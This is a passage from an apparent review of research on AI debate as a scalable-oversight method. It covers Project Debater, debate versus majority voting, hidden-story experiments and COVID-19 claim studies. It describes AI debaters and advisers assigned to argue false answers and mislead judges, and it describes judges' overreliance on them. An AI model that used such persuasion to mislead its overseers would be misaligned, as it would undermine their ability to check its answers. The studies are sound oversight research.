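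In a second test, 20 workers per motion read Project Debater's opening speech, a human expert's speech against the motion and Project Debater's reply, then rated whether the first speaker was giving a "decent performance". The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 for 50 of the 78 motions. The researchers acknowledged that this test did not compare Project Debater with an experienced human debater in the same role. Neither test measured whether the arguments were true or whether readers could judge the motion better afterwards.

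The system's failures show how little it understood the arguments it assembled. It produced arguments about livestock for a motion on increasing the use of artificial insemination. For a motion against subsidising athletes, it talked at length about how sport harms athletes' health and only partly addressed the subsidies. It also ran short of material. Its three speeches averaged 1,496 words in total on the motions where it did best, but only 793 where it did worst, because the newspapers contained too little on the topic or its strict filters had removed too much. The BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans* reports that IBM drew the topics for the 2018 event from a list of about 100 that it had screened for this reason.

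Slonim and colleagues concluded more broadly that the methods programs had used to master chess and Go would not carry over to debate. They argued that those methods worked because the games have a clear winner, moves whose value a program can calculate and, in some cases, huge records of past play, and that debate has none of these. This conflicts with OpenAI's proposal, in which Irving and colleagues wanted to use the same methods and let the judge's verdict determine a clear winner.

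The IBM researchers also doubted that a debater judged by people could win with a strategy people cannot follow. That seems too optimistic, because a listener can follow every sentence of a speech without noticing which of its features changed her mind.

### One model in place of the modules

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, returned to the speeches from IBM's evaluation. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write two 600-word speeches on each of the same topics. Five AI judges rated the old and new speeches, and all five scored GPT-4.1 above the human experts. No people rated the new speeches. On the old ones, the AI judges ranked the sources in roughly the same order as people had, but scored machine-written speeches much lower than people did. One judge gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points less than people had given them. So a general preference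 for machine-written text can't explain GPT-4.1's high scores, though the judges may still like something in its style that people would not.

GPT-4.1 had no article index, store of prepared arguments or template. Unlike Project Debater, a language model can also answer a point in an opponent's speech that nobody predicted. A single neural model can now find, order and rebut arguments, which had seemed implausible to IBM's researchers.

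A language model's arguments are harder for a judge to check than Project Debater's. Project Debater took its evidence from published articles, so each mined sentence had a source. A language model composes its own sentences and may cite a study that doesn't exist. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than an argument about cattle in a debate about human fertility, because a false claim from a good language model usually reads as well as a true one.

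### Debating to agree and debating before a judge

Once models could argue, researchers began to use the word "debate" for two procedures. One of these, multi-agent debate, is meant to produce a better answer. Several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) defines this as an iterative process of seeking consensus. No model has to defend a particular answer, and there is no judge.

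In the form of debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them. Agreement would defeat the purpose, so researchers who use truthful models often have to make them argue assigned positions. Unlike multi-agent debate, this procedure is designed to give a person something to judge, but writers often present results about multi-agent debate as evidence about "AI debate" in general.

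### Multi-agent debate against a simple vote

Multi-agent debate is usually more accurate than a single answer from one model. But it also generates many more answers, and a majority vote over many answers improves accuracy even if the models never communicate. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time. If nine attempts err independently, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. The real gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to make the same errors. A fair test must therefore compare debate with a vote over the same number of answers.

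Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison on seven benchmarks and found that voting alone accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. They explained the result with a mathematical model in which the exchange is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. If *pₜ* is the probability that a model is right after round *t*, then

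E[*pₜ₊₁* | everything up to round *t*] = *pₜ*.

A model with a 60% chance of being right may have a 75% or 45% chance after reading the others' answers, but on average it stays at 60%. On this account, discussion changes the models' answers without making them more accurate on average, and the gain in accuracy comes from the vote.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) is a larger comparison, using 23 small models with public weights. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was nine answers that the same model produced separately, without discussion. The last column of the table compares the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

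| Task | One answer | Multi-agent debate | Nine separate answers | Tokens, debate relative to nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 2.3 times |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 3.4 times |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 3.5 times |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 3.8 times |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims supported) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 4.1 times |

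On the first three tasks, the difference between debating and voting was indistinguishable from zero, and on the commonsense questions voting did better. The biography task had no vote. Instead, the researchers pooled the claims from nine separate drafts, which accounts for part of the large gap. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used more tokens because each model had to reread the others' answers in every round.

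Even when each team combined three different models, debate scored about one percentage point lower, across 80 teams, than a vote over the same models' separate answers. Debate had no advantage on harder problems either, scoring 54.3% on a set of difficult science questions where voting scored 54.9%. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, though many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

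Some of the bad results for debate may come from faulty tests. In an early version of one comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate trailed by 1.84 points. Some models' transcripts had grown so long that they left no room for a final answer, and the scoring counted the blank answers as errors. When the researchers gave these models more room, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. All of these models are also much weaker than the best current ones. Teams of only the strongest models in the study did 0.44 points better by debating, so stronger models might gain more from debate on problems that still challenge them.

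This is a reason not to assume that an answer is more reliable because several models discussed it first. It isn't evidence against using debate before a judge to explain decisions, since a vote gives a person only a number, such as seven out of nine copies agreeing, and no reasons to examine.

### Do the arguments go round in circles?

Rahwan also worried that two AI systems might argue in circles. Reed thought Project Debater's two-minute rebuttal in 2018 sounded increasingly like "mere repetition". This is unsurprising, since the system replied mainly with material it had gathered beforehand.

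The accuracy of language models in multi-agent debate tends to level off quickly. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams. Average accuracy was 84.6% when the models first answered separately and 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% for three more rounds. On the commonsense questions, it peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% by the fifth round. In tests by Choi and colleagues, one small model's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, a larger loss than their martingale model would suggest. Its accuracy on medical questions barely changed.

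Models in a debate may agree because they have found the right answer or because they have given in to the majority. Ferreira and colleagues found that models corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found much more conformity among teams of ten copies of a small model, which adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy recheck its work alone, and was no more accurate. The copies saw only shortened versions of one another's reasoning, so they may have had little to go on except how many copies gave each answer. Agreement is therefore a poor signal for ending a debate. Wang, Xie and colleagues warn in *From Debate to Decision* that stopping at consensus can commit a system confidently to a wrong answer.

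Unlike models that seek consensus, debaters before a judge lose if they concede, so they cannot drift into agreement. They can still run out of new things to say and repeat themselves, and experiments on consensus-seeking models can't show how soon that happens.

The part of Rahwan's problem of automating argument that concerns producing arguments is solved, since a model can argue either side of almost any question and answer its opponent. Making those arguments worth believing is still unsolved. In the worst case that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured, on about a third of the problems at least one of the ten copies found the correct answer but the final vote rejected it. Those teams needed a way to recognise the correct answer, which is the judge's job in a debate.

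## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Researchers testing whether a judge can recognise the correct answer in a debate need questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. Several experiments from 2022 to 2024 therefore used questions about a story that the debaters could read in full. In 2022 the judge had at most a few minutes to search the story, and in the later experiments the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted.

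### The stories and their questions

The stories came from QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions written by people who had read the whole text. The debate experiments mainly used old science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges could rarely guess the answers from general knowledge, because the plots are invented and few people have read the stories. In 91% of the debates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge started out giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

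QuALITY's makers gave some people only 45 seconds to read a text and let others read for as long as they liked. The later debate experiments used questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right. The experiments usually kept two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting.

Without a check on quotations, a debater could invent a scene and the judge would never know. In the later experiments, software therefore compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches. This check covers only the wording, so a genuine line can still mislead if the debater leaves out what happens next.

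### In 2022, passages helped and arguments did not

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers. For each question, one writer defended the correct answer and another the wrong one, each with an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

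The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to search the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages chosen for both answers, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and unhurried readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Workers answered 68.0% of these correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

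In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had answered the other.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, in which ten professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The sixteen judges were the better half of a trial group and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with passages alone, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

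Judges could also decline to answer. When the payment rules discouraged them from answering unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with or without the debate.

### Student debaters and a judge who asks questions

Michael and colleagues made the judge more dependent on the debaters by withholding the story altogether. Nineteen people debated and judged, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of checked quotations. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop.

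Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate had no advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, when the mix of participants had changed. The difference remained, though only just, when they allowed for who was judging. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

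When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges in consultancies. They chose the right answer 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the students did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used.

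### The invoice in "The Cool War"

One of the published debates is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian agent named Pashkov goes to Stockholm to switch places with an American colonel. The question is why he sells ammunition to two Cubans there. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

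The judge began at 50% for each answer. The debater defending the wrong answer had a strong quotation from Pashkov, who tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later scene in which Pashkov hears that the Cubans have been arrested with small arms and are blaming "a fat little Russian". The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, complaining that the honest debater had not mentioned arms.

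The honest debater pointed out that the quotation did mention them. The judge accepted this and moved to 60% for the right answer, but still didn't see how selling someone ammunition amounted to framing them. The honest debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov "dropped the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans" on the seat of a stolen car, and another showing that the authorities had found the car and the invoice.

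Meanwhile, the judge had asked the opponent for the full text of the sale. The opponent supplied it, including the sentence in which Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The judge ended up 99% confident in the right answer, noting that the evidence of framing came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it.

The planted invoice decided the verdict because it showed what Pashkov did with the Cubans, while the line about a "disturbance" showed only what he told them. The judge now knew enough to reach an accurate verdict and give a good reason for it, but still knew little about the rest of the plot. These experiments measured only the accuracy of verdicts, and none reports asking judges further questions about the story.

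In a consultancy on the same question, the adviser defended the wrong answer and kept returning to the "disturbance" line over 11 speeches. The adviser typed out the sentence about Pashkov pocketing the invoice but never mentioned that Pashkov later planted it. The judge asked for evidence on the other side, then for the first and last lines of the story. The judge suspected that the adviser was hiding something but still put 60% on the wrong answer.

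GPT-4 also debated the question. Both of its debaters used the "disturbance" line in each of their first five speeches, and each claimed the line supported its own side.

The researchers published this set because debate had succeeded where consultancy failed, so it illustrates how debate can help but not how often.

### AI debaters that people could judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). For each speech, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 drafts, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. Advisers in consultancies had 300 words, so the judge read about the same amount of text in both formats. The researchers tested 21 paid human judges on 47 questions.

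| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 60% for people without help comes from a separate set of questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the debates remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

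With an AI judge, the whole debate could run without people, but accuracy was 12 points lower. AI judges were overconfident, favoured longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

The researchers also varied the debaters' skill by using different models and different numbers of drafts. The AI judge reached more correct verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when the advisers were more persuasive. The researchers had selected the debaters' drafts only by how persuasive the judge would find them, without using the correct answers. This supports the 2018 claim that a contest to persuade can favour the truth, at least when the debaters can quote the evidence.

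The debaters could still improve considerably. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. It often left out a line from the story that would have proved the right answer or refuted the opponent.

### Judges that could have read the text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and either the same model or a weaker one as the judge.

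In three of the sets, including QuALITY, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Debate beat consultancy on these sets, and every judge except the weakest did better with debate than without help. But every judge did even better when it could read the text. This suggests that a debate is probably a poor substitute for reading the document behind a decision when a person has time to read it.

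In the other six sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters could only have an advantage in ability. Debate again beat consultancy, but it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the five text-only sets, GPT-3.5 did better with debates than alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, while the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse than they did alone.

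Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser defended whichever answer the model would have given. On questions about a text that the model could read and the judge could not, the model was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would have been right just as often. Judges were more accurate on these questions with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater defended the model's answer and the other opposed it.

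The adviser's advantage came with overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Judges believed a mistaken adviser about as readily as a correct one. In debates they caught many more of the model's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Debate is therefore most useful when the system is often wrong or when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. A person who asks a mostly reliable system minor questions may do better with a single explanation.

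### Why the results changed

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why they found a benefit from debate that had not appeared in the 2022 experiments. Their judges could not skim the story, could ask questions and could always demand another round, so the debaters had to expect a reply to anything they said.

Later evidence gives little support to the idea that more rounds help. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no clear difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges did equally well with one-turn and two-turn debates. But these judges were all AI models, and people may make better use of extra rounds. In a quarter of the human debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round.

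Questions from the judge don't seem to explain the change either. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This is surprising, given how useful the judge's questions look in "The Cool War".

Debating skill mattered in the later experiments. Judges did better when the debaters were students than when they were GPT-4, and better with GPT-4 Turbo than with weaker models. Stronger AI debaters also used longer and more accurate quotations, so part of their skill lay in finding evidence. It is less clear that a lack of skill explains the failures of 2022, because Parrish and colleagues gave a sample of their writers' arguments an average grade above 7 out of 10.

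The change in comparison condition may matter more than any of these. In 2022, the researchers compared arguments plus passages with the passages alone. Michael's group compared debate with consultancy, and Khan's group also compared it with no help. Debate could beat both consultancy and no help even if the arguments added nothing to the passages.

Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Dishonest debaters were more persuasive whenever they could add their own arguments. This agrees with the 2022 result that passages helped people but arguments did not. In a survey of 16 of Khan's human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

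The opponent still matters because they quote passages that a dishonest adviser would hide. In Michael's experiment, advisers quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet the advisers' judges were less accurate. In "The Cool War", the adviser and the debaters had the same story, but only the honest debater had a reason to mention the planted invoice.

Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments therefore probably came from having two opponents choose the evidence. How much the arguments helped human judges is unknown, because neither Michael's nor Khan's group gave them the quotations alone. People may need some argument to make sense of the quotations, since a line about an invoice on a car seat means little to someone who doesn't know what the invoice is for.

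### Is knowing more like reasoning better?

Researchers hid the story from the judge to simulate a future in which AI systems are far more capable than the people judging them. The simulation works only if lacking information puts a judge in much the same position as lacking ability.

A judge who lacks information is easier to help than one who lacks skill. A debater can give the missing information in a sentence, and a judge who has read the line about the invoice understands it as well as the debater does. But a debater cannot give the judge the ability to follow a difficult proof. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate exam questions before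 a weaker model, Claude 2, and found that the debates did not improve its answers.

Some knowledge is also impossible to quote. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, which comes from seeing many cases. A debater with such an intuition may be right but have no passage to show the judge.

Kenton and colleagues add two criticisms of QuALITY itself. If AI judges do as well after one round as after several, the test may give debaters little reason to expose flaws in each other's arguments, which is how debate is supposed to work. A perfect check on quotations may also be unrealistic, since many disputes have no agreed text to check against. Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on this check. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

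Tests without a hidden text have weaknesses too. A judge who can answer alone may ignore the debate, which would make debate look useless. Models at the time also tended to concede when told to defend a false answer to an exam question, which made judging too easy. QuALITY avoids both problems because the judge has to rely on the debaters, and a long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer.

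All of these results come from models that are now several generations old, and newer findings are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak judges, but Carro and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped people but not weaker AI models.

Hiding the story from the judge better represents cases where the person lacks information. When an Austrian phone operator refused CK a contract, she could not see the credit agency's data about her. Two debaters with access to her file could have quoted a false entry or an unpaid bill, much as the students quoted the invoice. Somebody she trusted would have had to check the extracts against the file. But if her score reflected a pattern across thousands of other customers, no extract from her own file would have revealed that pattern.

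## Debates about claims on which people already hold a view

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the Russian agent in Stockholm, but people usually have an opinion about a decision they dispute. A refused applicant thinks she would have paid her bills, and the clerk who handles her complaint may think the credit score is normally right. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias in judges. A judge with this bias can read both sides of a debate and take in only the side she already agreed with. If she was right from the start, her verdict will count as accurate even though the debate explained nothing to her.

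### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded what judges believed before testing them on 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the US and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

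In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. The copies could cite web pages that the judge couldn't read, including misinformation that supported the false answer. In each consultancy, one copy defended an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

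| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

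The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others, so their general views about the pandemic seem to have had little effect on their answers to these particular claims. Comparing the two groups is therefore a weak test of belief bias. Comparing judges by their initial confidence is more informative. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence and 33% of those given with high confidence, as one would expect if firm beliefs resist argument.

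In consultancies, however, judges gave up correct beliefs quite readily. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges who had been right were still right after a mistaken adviser contradicted them, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Debate made this less common among mainstream judges, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Part of this advantage may come from the choice of judges. All 68 judges took part in consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more practised and probably better at weighing arguments. Their similar accuracy beforehand doesn't rule this out, because that skill would matter only once they had arguments to weigh.

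Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The average improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser. A judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the average after consultancy.

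The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the debates while imitating each human judge, including that person's background and beliefs. It was right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But it agreed with the person it was imitating in only about two-thirds of the debates, so it is a poor predictor of how that person would react.

### Ten little-known technologies

Many people had heard arguments about masks and vaccines long before that experiment. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including exascale computers, mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. They reasoned that people with weaker beliefs might be easier to correct. They analysed responses from 507 people in five experiments, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

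For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific ones. The general pair about fusion concerned whether humans had achieved controlled fusion on Earth. One specific pair concerned whether the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, had set a record for sustained fusion energy or had failed to produce any plasma.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and wrote each one without seeing the other's turn for that round. They had no hidden text to quote from, so the judge decided without any checked evidence.

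Because Claude Opus 4.5 is trained to be truthful, a copy told to defend a false statement might reinterpret it until both sides said the same thing in different words. To prevent this, the researchers required each debater to argue from its own side's general statement and never to assume the other's. In a debate about US policy on supersonic flight, one debater points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that a US ban kept it off profitable routes. The other must maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so it replies that you cannot ban "something that doesn't functionally exist."

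The rule keeps the two sides apart, but it may also help the honest one, since the liar has to deny something as well known as Concorde. The liar may also be less persuasive because it doesn't believe its own position. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, models argued more persuasively for positions they already believed, although their arguments for the opposite positions were rated clearer in direct comparisons. A sincerely mistaken system might therefore be harder to defeat than one merely instructed to argue for a falsehood.

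### How much the debates helped

| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 12.4% | 20.2% |

Debate corrected 19 people and misled four. The gain was statistically significant even after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. But 57.6% is little better than guessing, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least this well about one time in eleven. People had started below 50%, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately made the false statements plausible, so much of the gain only brought them up to the level of guessing.

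Among people who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so more than half of them still chose the wrong answer after reading the debate. Among those who began with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. They tested the before-and-after change in each group separately and, for human judges, report no test comparing the two groups. A significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. Final accuracy was 8.8 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The difference in how much accuracy changed is clearer. Accuracy rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with consultancy, a gap that would arise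 by chance about one time in thirty, before any correction for multiple tests. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

The clearest difference is that debate misled fewer people than consultancy. Of the people who had been right beforehand, 4 out of 38 changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 18 out of 41 after a consultancy. Among those who had been wrong, debate corrected 35% and consultancy 41%. As with the COVID-19 claims, debate mostly protected correct beliefs and was no better than a single adviser at correcting wrong ones. This partly follows from the design of consultancy, in which half the advisers are wrong.

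### Related questions and confidence

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question instead of the one debated. They had been right 50.6% of the time on the original question and were right 58.4% of the time on the new one, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, because people who answered the debated question reached almost the same accuracy. But with so few people, the true difference between the two groups could be 13 percentage points or more in either direction, so the close match is weak evidence.

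Judges' confidence after a debate was a fairly useful signal of whether their verdicts were right. The researchers pooled these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion. Of all their verdicts, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy further and left only 27.6% of the verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' story debates, which used checked quotations, 94% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right.

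People's confidence was a much weaker indicator of their accuracy after a consultancy than after a debate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after a consultancy, a larger rise than after a debate, while their accuracy fell slightly.

### Three judges voting

Another way to deal with one person's bias is to ask several people. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but weighting produced only two more correct groups than simple voting.

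Voting exaggerates any movement across the 50% line. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If people's individual accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, the accuracy of a majority vote among three of them would rise from about 43% to 65%. This arithmetic explains some of the large gain from voting. When most people are wrong, voting lowers accuracy.

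Discussing a debate did not measurably improve the accuracy of people's votes. When people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

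### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI models, first without telling them what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% |
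| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's loss came close to significance. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the researchers compared debate and consultancy directly and found no difference in final accuracy.

The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but each of these models was more accurate before reading anything than people were after reading. Their training had probably covered many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information than in the story experiments and could easily confuse them.

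The smallest models also tended to choose the first argument. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, it was 83.3% and 42.4%. The problem seems to be the judge rather than the debate, because Claude Sonnet 4 read the same debates and showed no such effect. Irving and colleagues had treated this dependence on order as a warning about the debate.

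The researchers then instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. During the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false one. GPT-5.2 polarised more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not polarise, and its accuracy under the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Models that stuck to the false belief may have shown belief bias, or they may have been following their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

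Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer. In panels of copies of one model, judges who switched gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

### When people have already seen the system's answer

In the experiments above, people encountered each answer as a claim that somebody had been told to defend. A refused applicant, by contrast, knows what the system decided and may assume it had good reasons. The paper *Confirmation bias*, which Gabriel Recchia and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, studies this situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the related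 tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence.

The paper first re-examines a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman's group credited this partly to clever questioning. Recchia's group found in the transcripts that, on factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. They suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

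A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can be right more often than either of them alone, without evaluating the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-way questions and guesses the rest, which makes her right 70% of the time. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she copies the model instead of guessing, she will be right 85% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything she does. The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, where people had no knowledge of their own, the researchers found no such pattern.

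They then ran two experiments with questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, after learning that it was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, in effect a debate of one turn each. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only questioned it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model or the other group.

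The arguments did make people defer less to the model. According to the *Confirmation bias* paper's fuller account of this experiment, someone who began undecided would typically have moved to about 83% confidence in the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% with them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more often right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. Overall, though, the final probabilities of people who had read both arguments were less accurate, perhaps because deferring to a model that is right three times out of four improves calibration.

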